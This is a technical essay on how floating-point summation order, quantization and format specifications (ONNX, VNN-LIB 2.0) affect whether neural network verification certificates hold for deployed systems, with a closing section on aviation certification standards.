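For tensor cores, FPRev uses trees in which one node can add several terms at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) examines NVIDIA's Ampere generation with 16-bit inputs in more detail. Its tests indicate that the hardware multiplies with extra precision, aligns a group of products by cutting off low bits, adds them, and normalises only at the end. A verifier would need a bit-level model like this in place of the classical bound, because truncation can violate that bound.

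Yang and colleagues used similar probes on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library. In one product with 576 terms per sum, for example, they placed a small number alongside two large ones that cancel, and found that the library splits each sum into three parts of 192 terms. They then wrote their own kernels to follow the specification they had recovered. On 110,813 random matrix shapes in 16-bit arithmetic, the kernels' outputs matched the library's bit for bit in all but 60 cases.

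Those 60 cases came from a bug in cuBLAS. Multiplying matrices of ones should return the number of terms in each sum. For one shape with 8,648 terms, the library returned 8,640, because it divided the work into whole steps of 64 and dropped the last eight terms. The error of 8 exceeds the classical rounding-error bound for this sum, which is about 4.5, so a certificate based on that bound would not cover the result. PyTorch's ordinary matrix product does not reach the faulty code. Still, a certificate that covers every summation order assumes that the kernel adds all the terms, and nobody had checked that assumption for a widely used library.

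### Pinning the order down

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For matrix products, the new kernel uses one configuration for all sizes. Attention needs more care, because the server has to split long sums to keep the processor busy. The usual method chooses the number of parts according to the load, so it might divide a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250. The new kernel instead fixes the size of each part at 256 terms, which divides the same sum into three full parts and one of 232.

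With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The matrix products were about 20% slower than NVIDIA's, and a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the widely used inference engine SGLang has since built on this work.

"Deterministic" often means repeatable only under the same settings. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a deterministic bfloat16 version of a language model on 32 questions. It gave the same answers whenever they repeated a run without changing the settings, but 3 answers changed when they grouped the questions into batches of four, and 7 changed when they also spread the model over four processors.

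Library settings come with similar conditions. Yang and colleagues report that Intel's oneMKL guarantees bitwise identical results only while the program, the processor's instruction set and the number of threads stay the same. PyTorch limits its guarantee to one release on one platform. A certificate that relies on such a setting is subject to the same conditions.

How much a fixed order of addition slows a program depends on which changes must leave the results the same. Rhyner and colleagues list reported slowdowns of 2% for a training system that only repeats its own runs and 22–63% for one whose results don't change with batch size or with how the model is split across processors. A system that reproduces results across different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. Yang and colleagues show that some of the slowdown is avoidable. They changed a compiler so that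 it always adds in a balanced tree, and let it rearrange the data to suit that tree. Of 27 kernels, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached with a free choice of order.

They also built a checker that compares two compiled kernels without running them. It reconstructs each kernel's summation tree from its assembly code and reports the kernels as equivalent only if the trees match. Across 51,152 kernel configurations, every pair it reported as equivalent produced bitwise identical outputs in tests. The checker is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to recognize equivalent kernels. It sorted 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 classes, although their outputs fell into only 266.

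This suggests that a verifier could prove claim F for one reference kernel, and the checker could then extend the proof to every kernel with the same tree. The weak point is the translation from assembly to machine code, during which NVIDIA's assembler may reorder a sum. The graphics driver sometimes does this translation when the program loads, so a driver update can change the program's arithmetic even if its code stays the same.

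Rhyner and colleagues point out that vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix products differently, so chips from different manufacturers can give different bits even when they add in the same order.

### Integer arithmetic

Integer sums avoid the problem because they involve no rounding. If weights and activations are 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, no product exceeds 2¹⁴ in absolute value, and a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them. A layer with 784 or 3,072 inputs therefore can't overflow, whatever the order of addition. Rounding happens once per neuron, after the sum. For a network like this, claims F and E coincide if every device applies the same rule for that final rounding.

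The effect of overflow depends on the hardware. Mistry and colleagues describe two conventions. With wrap-around, a result that is too large continues from the other end of the range, so in signed 8-bit arithmetic 100 + 100 gives −56. This addition is still associative, and a sum that overflows partway through is still correct if the final total fits. With saturation, a result that is too large becomes the largest representable number. If a processor saturates after every addition, order matters again. For example, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Mistry and colleagues, like Henzinger and colleagues, saturate only the finished sum.

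Integer networks are common in practice. Henzinger and colleagues mention that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks. For a small embedded network, using integer arithmetic is probably the simplest way to give a verifier an exact target, although the proof can still be hard to find.

However, converting a network to integers changes the function it computes, often by much more than float32 rounding does. Mistry and colleagues give a small network whose output is always at least 2.09375 in floating point. With four bits after the binary point, that number becomes 2.0625, because the conversion rounds it down to a multiple of 1/16. The fixed-point network's smallest output is also 2.0625, so the property fails.

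Using more bits for the weights does not always help. Suppose a classifier's margin is 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c − 1.19d, and all four inputs equal 1. The exact margin is 0.01, so the classifier is right. The table shows the effect of rounding the weights to the nearest fixed-point number.

| Bits after the binary point | 0.4 becomes | 1.19 becomes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.25 | −0.125 |
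| 4 | 0.375 | 1.1875 | −0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 1.1875 | 0.03125 |

The classifier is right with two bits, wrong with three or four, and right again with five. A proof for one bit width therefore does not apply to a wider or narrower version. Henzinger and colleagues report that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner constructed a network in 2020 that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the precision, and then observed the same discrepancy in networks found in practice.

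There are two ways to verify a quantized network. One is to verify the integer network directly, at the exact bit width it will use when deployed. The other is to show that the original network's margin always exceeds the largest change that quantization can cause, in which case the quantized network keeps the same classifications.

That condition is hard to meet with few bits. Rounding a weight to four bits after the binary point can change it by up to 1/32. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is then 24.5, and later layers can amplify it. With eight bits, the worst-case error is still about 1.5. A useful guarantee requires either more bits or an analysis that uses the actual weights and inputs.

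### Exact sums

Higher floating-point precision reduces disagreement between platforms but does not remove it. Schlögl and colleagues ran one model on a set of ordinary processors and got nine different outputs in float32 and four in float64. Float16 gave only three, because coarse rounding hides small differences, but there was no apparent pattern in which processors agreed.

Computing each sum exactly and rounding once at the end gives the same result whatever the order of addition. The usual objection is that this is slow, and Rhyner and colleagues cite an earlier method that makes matrix products up to 16 times slower. Their own system, CertiSum, takes advantage of the fact that ordinary float32 addition is often already exact.

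CertiSum works with a 4-bit format, MXFP4, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. Every number is a small integer times half its block's scale, so all the products in a dot product are integers in some common unit. Let a_k and b_k be the two factors of each product as integers. If

Σ |a_k b_k| < 2²⁴,

then no partial sum, in any order, needs more than 24 significant bits. Float32 can represent them all exactly, so no addition rounds. (Separate checks rule out overflow and subnormals.)

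The running example fails this test, as it should, because the absolute values of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ add up to more than 2²⁵. The sum of 512 ones and the same two large terms also fails.

Computing the test sum for every output would take as much work as the matrix product. CertiSum starts with a bound that is faster to compute, such as the sum of all |a_k| times the largest |b_k|, and moves to tighter bounds if that fails. If an output passes no test, CertiSum recomputes it exactly, for example with wide integers. When Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix-product outputs needed at most 24 bits.

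With CertiSum, 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion parameters produced identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA processors. With the vendors' own kernels, the two runs differed from the first step, and the median difference in training loss was 0.75%. On the larger inputs tested, exactness made a training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than ordinary MXFP4 training. CertiSum also gave the same answers to the 32 test questions under every batch size and layout.

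Exact sums would fix the target of verification and also shrink the rounding allowance. The only rounding left would be the final one, with an error of at most u times the result. For the earlier neuron with 784 products, the allowance would fall from about 0.001 to 0.00000006 if the products sum to 1.

This does not bring a 4-bit network close to its real-valued original. MXFP4 stores only eight magnitudes per scale (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and rounding activations to them between layers changes the function far more than float32 additions do. A proof would have to cover this rounding too. The guarantee also assumes that the hardware returns the exact result whenever float32 can represent it.

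### Delayed rounding in hardware

A more ambitious idea is to build hardware that behaves like real arithmetic. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, July 2026) proposes computing the leading digits of every number first and producing further digits only when a later step needs them. For example, if the leading digits show that a sum is negative, ReLU returns zero and the remaining digits need not be computed.

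In the running example, (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, the leading digits cancel. A lazy processor would keep computing digits until it found the sign of x, whereas a float32 kernel has already rounded x away. If every step were computed lazily, a proof of claim R would apply directly to the device.

Kushner and colleagues have finished the software and used it to measure how many digits one example image classifier needs. They represent each number as a list of 8-bit floating-point blocks, most significant first. In the convolution layers, one block was enough for 99.6% of 5.29 million comparisons, and none needed more than two. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, needed more than one block in 18.3% of its 3.63 million comparisons, and 1,151 blocks in the worst case. The extreme cases were exact ties, which extra digits could not separate.

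Kushner and colleagues have not finished the hardware, a systolic array (a grid of simple units that pass digits to their neighbours), and are still working on the circuit that adds two numbers. The digit counts suggest that most of the arithmetic could stop early, but they come from one network, and the software version has significant overhead. The team gives no figures for speed or energy use, so it is too early to tell whether such a chip could compete with ordinary float32 hardware.

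## Saying which arithmetic a specification means

A verifier usually reads two files. One holds the network, normally in the ONNX format, and the other holds a query, written in VNN-LIB, that gives the input region and the property to check. For years, neither file specified whether the query was about real or floating-point numbers.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in December 2025, lets users choose which arithmetic a query uses. But the float32 meaning of a network still depends on ONNX, which does not define it exactly.

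### Queries without number types

Take the neuron with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ once more. Its first and last inputs are 1 and its middle input is x, so over the reals its output y equals x. To check that y > 0 for every x from 0.25 to 1, one could write this query in VNN-LIB 1.0:

```
(assert (and (<= 1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.25 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 1.0 X2) (<= X2 1.0)))
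(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

Names that begin with X stand for inputs, and names that begin with Y stand for outputs. The last line negates the property because the solver searches for a violation. "Satisfiable" means some input makes all four assertions true, and that input is a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means no such input exists, so the property holds.

A solver that works over the reals should return "unsatisfiable", because y = x. A solver that models a float32 kernel adding from left to right should return "satisfiable", because that kernel returns 0 on the whole region. Both answers are correct. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 gave authors no way to specify which number type they expected.

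They list other faults in version 1.0. It had no formal syntax, so solvers accepted incompatible variants of it. It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a solver answered a query correctly. A query could describe only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people first had to merge them into a single ONNX file, which was not what they would later run.

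### What ONNX defines

The missing types matter more because the network file has no exact meaning. An ONNX file records that a tensor (an array of numbers) holds float32 values, but it does not specify exactly how to compute with them.

The ONNX specification, which is in prose, treats a model as a function that should give the same output for the same input. It does not assume any particular way of running the model. A runtime, the program that executes ONNX models, may replace a function's definition with an optimised kernel.

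Matrix products account for most of a network's arithmetic. ONNX defines its *MatMul* operator in one line, as a matrix product that behaves like NumPy's function of the same name. It lists the permitted number types but doesn't specify the order of summation. Xie and colleagues found that the order in NumPy's matrix products varies with the hardware, so NumPy can't serve as an exact reference.

Some definitions do deal with special values. ONNX defines *Gemm* as αAB + βC and specifies that C does not contribute when β is zero. Over the reals, the rule is redundant because zero times any number is zero. In float32, zero times infinity is NaN, so the rule changes the result if C contains an infinity.

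ONNX also doesn't fix the precision of the running total. Suppose a float16 matrix product has to add 2,048, 1 and 1, in that order. Between 2,048 and 4,096, float16 numbers are 2 apart, so a float16 total stays at 2,048. A float32 total reaches 2,050, which float16 can represent. According to *Numerical Precision in ONNX and AI Inference*, a guide by the software company emmtrix, both ways of adding conform to ONNX, and ONNX's own tests accept results within a tolerance. A June 2025 proposal would add an attribute for the type of the running total in a matrix product, but ONNX had not adopted it when emmtrix wrote the guide.

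TOSA, another set of operators for neural networks, already has such a setting for convolutions, as the forum thread *TOSA Missing accumulator attributes* explains. The setting would not be enough for the neuron above, because its three summation orders give three different functions even when they all use a float32 total.

### A safety profile for ONNX

A working group formed in 2024 to write a safety-related profile of ONNX, meaning a subset of the format with precise semantics. Roy and colleagues noted in 2026 that the group had announced no release date. The programme of a workshop at the 2026 DATE conference, *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, includes a talk on the group's "initial results". In mid-2026 Critical Software, a participating company, still described its work as helping to define the profile. No finished version appears to have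 come out by early December 2026.

An offshoot of the project gives an idea of what the profile could provide. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 collection of specifications and code, explains each operator in words, formulas and examples, then defines it mathematically in Why3, a program verification tool. It also gives a step-by-step program for the operator, with a proof that the program matches the mathematical definition, and Why3 translates the program into C. Such a program has to add the products in a definite order, so it fixes the order that ONNX's definition leaves open, at least for anyone who runs that code. The collection covers only some of the operators.

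### Typed queries

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query about the neuron looks like this:

```
(declare-network neuron
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (== X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.25))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0,2] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

A complete file begins with a line giving the VNN-LIB version. The declaration gives a number type and a shape for each input and output. Here the input is a row of three float32 numbers and the output is a single float32 number. The user supplies the ONNX file separately when starting the solver, and the declaration does not refer to it.

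Roy and colleagues could not take the meaning of float32 from ONNX, since ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. They therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a set of definitions that somebody has to supply for each version of ONNX's operators. The theory maps every number type to a set of values, for example float32 to the set of all 32-bit floating-point numbers, and every model to the exact mathematical function it computes. It also defines the comparisons and arithmetic inside the assertions.

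A theory gives the query a precise meaning. The query is satisfiable if some inputs of the declared types, together with the outputs of the model's function, make every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to make sure that its definitions are consistent with one another.

The solver takes the theory from the operator version in the ONNX file, not from the query, and should stop with an error if a query involves two files with different versions. Exporting the same network again under a newer version of ONNX can therefore change the meaning of an unedited query, so Roy and colleagues stress that users need to record both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions.

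Float32 semantics also affects the assertions. The constants in the example are exact in float32, but 0.1 is not. If the theory rounds it to the nearest float32 number, it becomes about 0.1000000015, so a region that ends at 0.1 contains an input outside the same region over the reals.

NaN needs more care, because an output of NaN escapes a search for y ≤ 0, as described earlier. An author can catch it by changing the last assertion to

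```
(assert (or (<= Y[0,0] 0.0) (!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])))
```

because NaN is the only value that differs from itself. Over the reals the extra condition is never true and does no harm.

### The type "real"

Many existing solvers treat every network as a function on the real numbers. To avoid excluding them from the standard, Roy and colleagues added a special type called "real". Anyone who uses it in a query explicitly permits the solver to treat the network as a real-valued function, and accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as executed. A query that uses this type has to use it throughout, so in the example, real would replace float32 in both declarations.

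The type has its own theory, built from the ordinary one. This theory keeps the same ONNX model and checks only that the shapes match, then replaces the model's function with a real-valued one. Somebody still has to define that function. For a matrix product or a ReLU, there is only one sensible choice. The choice is less clear for a node that converts numbers to another format, since a real-valued version could either ignore the conversion or round.

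| Type and theory | Correct answer to the example | What "unsatisfiable" means |
|---|---|---|
| real | unsatisfiable | No real x in the region gives an exact output of 0 or less |
| float32, adding from left to right | satisfiable | No float32 x makes this kernel return 0 or less |
| float32, cancelling the large terms first | unsatisfiable | No float32 x makes this kernel return 0 or less |
| float32, order not fixed | depends on the kernel | Nothing definite |

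The first row is claim R from earlier, and the next two are claim F with different recipes.

It is less clear whether a "real" query also allows rounding errors in the solver. The formal definition uses exact real numbers, so a solver that misses a real-valued counterexample because of its own rounding gives a wrong answer. MIPVerify's failure to find the hidden switch in Zombori and colleagues' network would therefore count as an error even for a real query. The wording around the definition is looser. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, describes such queries as having "approximate real-number semantics", and Roy and colleagues warn of numerical imprecision without separating the solver's from the network's. Solver developers could conclude that both kinds of imprecision are allowed. The formal definition is the better guide, because under the looser reading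 an "unsatisfiable" result would not be a proof about any function.

### What a float32 type leaves open

A network theory has to assign one function to each model, so whoever writes the float32 theory for ONNX must choose an order for adding the neuron's three products, although ONNX allows any order. If they choose left to right, the query covers only kernels that add in that order. If nobody supplies a theory, each solver's developers have to choose, and two solvers can give different answers to the same query even when it specifies types.

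One way to fix the order of operations is to write the network as a C program, as Manino and colleagues do, but the query is then about that program rather than the ONNX file. The number format can also differ from the declared one. According to emmtrix, some NVIDIA processors can run float32 matrix products in a mode called TF32, which keeps 10 fraction bits of each factor instead of 23.

Claim E, which covers every permitted order, does not fit this framework directly, because under E a deployed network has a set of possible outputs for each input. A theory could instead map a model and an input to a set of outputs. The query would then be satisfiable if any output in the set violated the property.

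VNN-LIB 2.0 also can't express a deviation bound such as "the float32 output is within 0.01 of the real-valued output". A query can include several networks and declare that two of them have the same structure but different number types. However, an assertion may not compare or add numbers of different types, and "real" may not appear beside float32. A verifier that relies on a deviation bound, like Murray's certifier, has to prove it by other means.

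### Support in solvers

With the announcement, Daggitt offered parsing libraries in several programming languages and a plan for students to help upgrade existing solvers. In January 2026, the organisers of VNN-COMP presented versions 1.0 and 2.0 side by side at a session for prospective participants. Roy and colleagues later reported that the teams behind several leading solvers had committed to the new standard and that the 2026 competition would use benchmarks written in it.

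None of these statements mentions a solver that answers float32 queries. A solver can adopt the format without answering them, because the standard lets it support only part of the language and report which part. Some tools that generate queries also work only with real numbers. Vehicle, a higher-level specification language, requires users to declare every network as a function from real tensors to real tensors. For now, the main effect of version 2.0 is probably to make the old assumption of real arithmetic explicit in the query.

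### A verifier with a declared target

A verifier's developers can also specify the target arithmetic themselves. PyRAT, which the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, came second in the 2024 competition. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* defines the network as a function on the real numbers and states that PyRAT is sound for real arithmetic.

PyRAT itself computes in floating point, but it applies the directed rounding described earlier to every operation, so its final interval contains every exact output of the network.

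The choice of target affects which proof steps are valid. PyRAT bounds an increasing function on an interval by evaluating it at the two ends. This is correct for PyRAT's target but can be wrong for float32, as it is for SoftSign.

PyRAT's pessimistic rounding works only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time. Tsao and Talbot explain that the GPU version lacks the guarantee because it relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding mode. PyRAT can therefore give a proof about the real-valued network in one run and an unproved approximation in another, so anyone relying on its verdict needs to know which processor was used and whether the rounding was on.

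### Model, arithmetic and proof in one system

TorchLean avoids much of the ambiguity by defining the network, its arithmetic and the property inside the proof assistant Lean. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its proof checker, so without an extra assumption, no proof can use the fact that 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in float32.

George and colleagues therefore wrote their own version of float32, IEEE32Exec, in ordinary Lean code. It stores a number as 32 bits and carries out the IEEE operations on those bits, following the IEEE rules for signed zeros, subnormals, infinity and NaN. Lean can run this code and also prove theorems about it.

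Bits are awkward in proofs about rounding error, so there is a second definition, FP32, which does without them. It computes the exact real result of each operation and then rounds it to float32. A theorem for each core operation connects the two definitions. For addition it has the form

toReal(x ⊕ y) = round(toReal(x) + toReal(y)),

where x ⊕ y is the bit-level sum and toReal turns a bit pattern into the number it represents. The theorem holds for finite values, and George and colleagues extend it from single operations to whole expressions.

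With x = 0.75, the expression (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ equals 0.75 over the reals but 0 in both IEEE32Exec and FP32. IEEE32Exec adds the bit patterns of 2²⁴ and 0.75 and gets the pattern for 16,777,216. FP32 computes the real sum, 16,777,216.75, and rounds it to the same number. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 in both.

TorchLean relates the float32 result to the real one with lemmas that bound the error of each rounding and combine these bounds across the network. In the example, the float32 output is within 1 of x for every x between 0 and 1. A proof that the real-valued output is at most 1 therefore implies that the float32 output is at most 2. It does not imply that the float32 output is positive, which is false for this order. VNN-LIB cannot express this link between the two outputs.

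IEEE32Exec is very slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage of the search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. The bit-level arithmetic may not explain the whole difference, because the two programs differ in other ways.

For 30 competition-style digit-recognition problems, George and colleagues instead used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers. TorchLean's own methods proved up to 6 of the 30 properties, and an external program found bounds strong enough for 13. The checks ran in arithmetic that is opaque to Lean's proof checker, so these results depend on an assumption about the runtime.

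A claim about a deployed network can depend on several facts that TorchLean does not prove:

| Assumption | Why it lies outside the proof |
|---|---|
| The processor's float32 operations agree with IEEE32Exec | Lean proves theorems about the definition, not the chip |
| Lean's built-in floating-point numbers behave as expected | They are opaque to the proof checker |
| Bounds on functions such as the exponential are correct | An external library may supply them |
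| The imported network and property match the original files | A Python program converts them from ONNX and VNN-LIB |
| Each GPU kernel agrees with the definition of its operator | The kernels are C and CUDA code |

The agreement in the last row is only approximate, and George and colleagues write it with "≈" instead of "=". If each of a kernel's scores can be off by up to δ, somebody has to find δ for that kernel and prove a margin greater than 2δ.

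## What a certificate asserts about a running system

A certificate is a theorem about a function, but the people who rely on it want to know about a machine. Suppose a verifier certifies an image classifier as robust at an image x within distance ε. To conclude that the running system gives every image in that region the same class, one needs five premises:

1. The system runs the same weights, connected in the same way, as the network that the verifier analysed.
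2. It encodes images in the same way before they reach the network.
3. It computes in the arithmetic that the certificate covers, including the number format, the rounding mode and the treatment of subnormals.
4. It adds the terms of each sum in the order that the proof assumes, or the proof covers every order that the system might use.
5. The verifier's own calculation is sound for its target.

If one of these is false, the system may still be robust, but the certificate is no longer a reason to believe it.

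The premise about weights and connections can fail when a network is converted or run. Cordeiro and colleagues use "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a verifier analyses and the program that runs. Verifiers usually read an ONNX file, and most publications assume that a guarantee about the file extends to the original implementation. But conversion to ONNX is still largely manual, and nobody verifies the result. The runtime may then fuse layers to save time. George and colleagues add that some exporters record only the operations executed in one run, so they can miss a branch that another input would take. If the verified network has the wrong padding at the image border, its certificate is still a valid proof, but it covers a computation that nobody intended.

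The encoding matters because a network is only one part of a program. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about the whole program into three lemmas. Let e be the function that encodes an object, such as a photograph, as numbers, f the network, and u the function that turns the network's output into a decision.

- The network f has some property Ξ.
- For any network g with property Ξ, the combination u ∘ g ∘ e has a property Φ, which is about photographs and decisions.
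- Any program that uses a combination with property Φ has the property Ψ that people care about, for example that a car stops for pedestrians.

A neural network verifier proves only the first lemma, and the proof is useful only if f is the function that runs. Errors in e can be larger than rounding errors in f. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured 6% difference in accuracy for a whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. Float32 rounding inside the network rarely has an effect that large.

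A certificate proved over the real numbers fails the premise about arithmetic on every ordinary computer, because these machines compute in floating point. The inference from the certificate to the running system can still hold if the exact margin is proved to exceed E, a bound on how far the computed margin can deviate from it, over the whole region. This proof replaces the premises about arithmetic and the order of operations.

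### One classifier, three certificates

Suppose a handwritten-digit classifier runs in float32 on a graphics processor and classifies a test image as a 7. Three verifiers certify the image at ε = 0.3, each for a different verification target.

- The real-valued certificate means that for every image within 0.3 of this one, including images that no computer can store, exact arithmetic gives 7 the highest score.
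- The float32 certificate with a deviation bound means that for every float32 image within 0.3, the computed score for 7 is the highest in any order of addition, as long as every operation is an ordinary float32 operation that rounds to nearest.
- The single-kernel certificate means that for every float32 image within 0.3, this compiled program, adding in this order, computes the highest score for 7.

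| Change | Real-valued | Float32 with deviation bound | Single kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| New library version | Theorem unaffected | Survives if the new kernels still use ordinary float32 sums | Survives only if the arithmetic and its order stay the same |
| Different batch size | Theorem unaffected | Survives if only the order changes | Survives only if the order does not depend on the batch |
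| Another GPU | Theorem unaffected | Survives if the GPU really computes in float32 | Lapses unless somebody shows that the new kernel returns the same bits |
| Switch to bfloat16 | True of the old weights only | Lapses | Lapses |

The real-valued certificate looks the most durable only because it describes the network in exact arithmetic rather than the running system. After each change to that system, somebody still has to argue that the computed scores are close enough to the exact ones.

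The switch to bfloat16 affects all three because it usually changes the weights as well as the arithmetic. The format has 8 significant bits, so rounding a weight can change it by about 0.4%, and the rounded weights define a different real-valued network. Rounding the inputs too can change each product by about 0.8%. If the absolute values of a neuron's 784 products add up to 20, the resulting error can be as large as 0.16, even if the hardware adds the products exactly. The corresponding allowance for float32 sums was about 0.001.

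### The case for real numbers

The same real-valued proof can be used for every device that runs the network, and the tools that produce such proofs are by far the most efficient. Properties stated over real numbers are also easy to understand. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property written by its designers requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property concerns distances and angles, and its meaning does not depend on whether a particular distance is a float32 number.

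No ordinary computer runs the real-valued function, and *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) raises this objection for networks that control physical systems. An earlier method, VerSAILLE, gives strong guarantees for such networks but assumes real arithmetic. Efficient controllers often use low-precision fixed-point numbers, which make rounding errors larger.

One can reply that a real-valued proof is the first half of a longer proof. Avionics offers a precedent, though it doesn't involve neural networks. NASA's DAIDALUS library defines when an aircraft is "well clear" of surrounding traffic, and several of its properties have been proved assuming ideal real arithmetic. *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, by Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, addresses the step from those definitions to a floating-point program.

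A guarantee about a neural network's floating-point execution could combine a real-number proof with a proved bound E on how far the floating-point outputs deviate from the real-number ones. Existing verifiers could supply the real-number proof by checking that the margin always exceeds E instead of zero. This is a small change for the verifier, but someone would still have to prove that E holds over the whole input region. VNN-LIB's "real" type makes it easier to notice that this bound is missing, but does not provide one.

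### The case for standard float32

A float32 certificate that covers every summation order remains valid through changes the operator may never know about, such as an autotuner choosing another kernel. On most of the ordinary models Murray tested, covering every order reduced the certification rate by at most a few percentage points, though the reduction was much larger on CIFAR-10.

Many systems do not meet the assumptions because they use TF32, truncating tensor cores or Winograd convolution. The assumptions are still easier to check than a complete recipe for the computation. An engineer can turn TF32 off and select a direct convolution algorithm without knowing the order of every sum. Checking is harder for closed-source libraries, where outsiders can only infer from tests which algorithm runs.

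A second objection is that the bound doesn't use information about the summation order. A team that has fixed its order gains nothing from a proof that also covers all the others, and it loses certificates that a tighter bound would prove. But even partial information helps, since knowing only the height of the summation tree gives a much smaller bound.

### The case for the exact computation

Szász and colleagues argue that verification should target the deployed network, which they regard as a fundamentally different mathematical object from the real-valued one. Verification is meant to guarantee the safety of the network that runs, so a proof about any other network needs an additional argument that the result carries over. Their order-sensitive and precision-sensitive networks show how badly that argument can fail.

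They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, because the problem would otherwise take too much computation. The best case is a deterministic system whose order of operations, precision and rounding rules are all known, because bound propagation can then follow them. Even then, the intervals may be too wide to prove much.

Szász and colleagues also argue that verifiers should be prepared for every order of operations, because the possible orders in a complex environment are very hard to model. Whether to verify for every order or for one known order depends on the system. A proof for a single order can be enough for a flight computer that runs one frozen program, but not for a shared server whose batch size depends on other users' requests, unless its operator installs kernels that use the same order for every batch size.

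The strongest practical objection to these proofs is that a driver update can invalidate a single-kernel certificate, even if the new order of operations is just as accurate as the old one. Yang and colleagues' equivalence checker could make some of the repeated proofs unnecessary, and the objection barely applies to integer networks that cannot overflow.

Cordeiro and colleagues are less strict about what must be verified. They write that people should ideally verify the actual programs, but they consider it equally acceptable to prove that guarantees about the verified network extend to its implementations. This seems logically right, because a real-valued proof with a sound deviation bound and a direct proof about the float32 program both establish that the program is robust. Whichever takes less work is preferable. A real-valued proof without the bound does not establish the program's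 robustness.

### Who chose the weights

How much the missing bound matters depends on what could go wrong. If a team trained the network and worries only about accidents, the argument from slack is fairly strong, since Murray's search found no false certificates on ordinary image models at the usual radii. For a product where a mistake would do little harm, a real-valued certificate and tests on the deployed system may be enough, although together they are evidence rather than proof.

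An attacker who chooses inputs can search for cases that rarely happen by accident. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who created misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations. On a shared server, an attacker might influence that order by sending other requests at the same time.

If an attacker chose the weights, experience with ordinary networks does not apply. An attacker who knows the deployment environment can place the harmful behaviour where the real-valued function and the computed one differ, and a real-valued certificate then gives almost no assurance about the system. A single-kernel certificate covers only the current configuration, and the attacker may have designed the network to misbehave after the next library update or on the processor that the operator is likely to buy next. A deviation bound that covers every order of operations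 rules this out within ordinary float32 arithmetic. Weights from an untrusted source therefore need a proof that includes rounding.

### What aviation certification asks for

Aviation rules cover the step from a trained network to a running one because approval applies to a particular system on particular hardware. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly drafting ED-324, also called ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems. In an August 2025 presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) explain that existing standards are insufficient because engineers can trace ordinary source code back to functional requirements but cannot directly trace a design that a machine developed.

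The draft and the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both describe a development process shaped like a W. Developers train and verify a model in the first V, then implement it on the target hardware and verify it again in the second. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the draft's main objective for the second V is "semantics preservation", meaning the trained model keeps its behaviour on the target hardware.

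The objective leaves open how closely the two must agree. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose an interpretation from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. The draft places an unambiguous description of the model between the two stages, and they distinguish four levels of detail for it:

| Level | What the description fixes |
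|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical formulas over real numbers or integers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is outside its range |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh |
| SL3 | The hardware's registers and arithmetic units, fused operations and the rounding mode |

SL0 corresponds to claim R, which is about the real-valued network, and SL3 corresponds to claim F, which is about one fixed recipe. By one assessment, ONNX more or less reaches SL0 but not SL1, because it records number formats without defining what happens outside their range.

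At SL3 the target system reproduces the trained model's outputs bit for bit, so everything developers verified about the trained model also holds in the aircraft. Gabreau and colleagues studied an exact implementation of ACAS Xu in 2024, using the draft standard. Valot and colleagues report that it took a lot of work, because so many parts of the training software affect the result. The implementation would also apply to only one version of that software.

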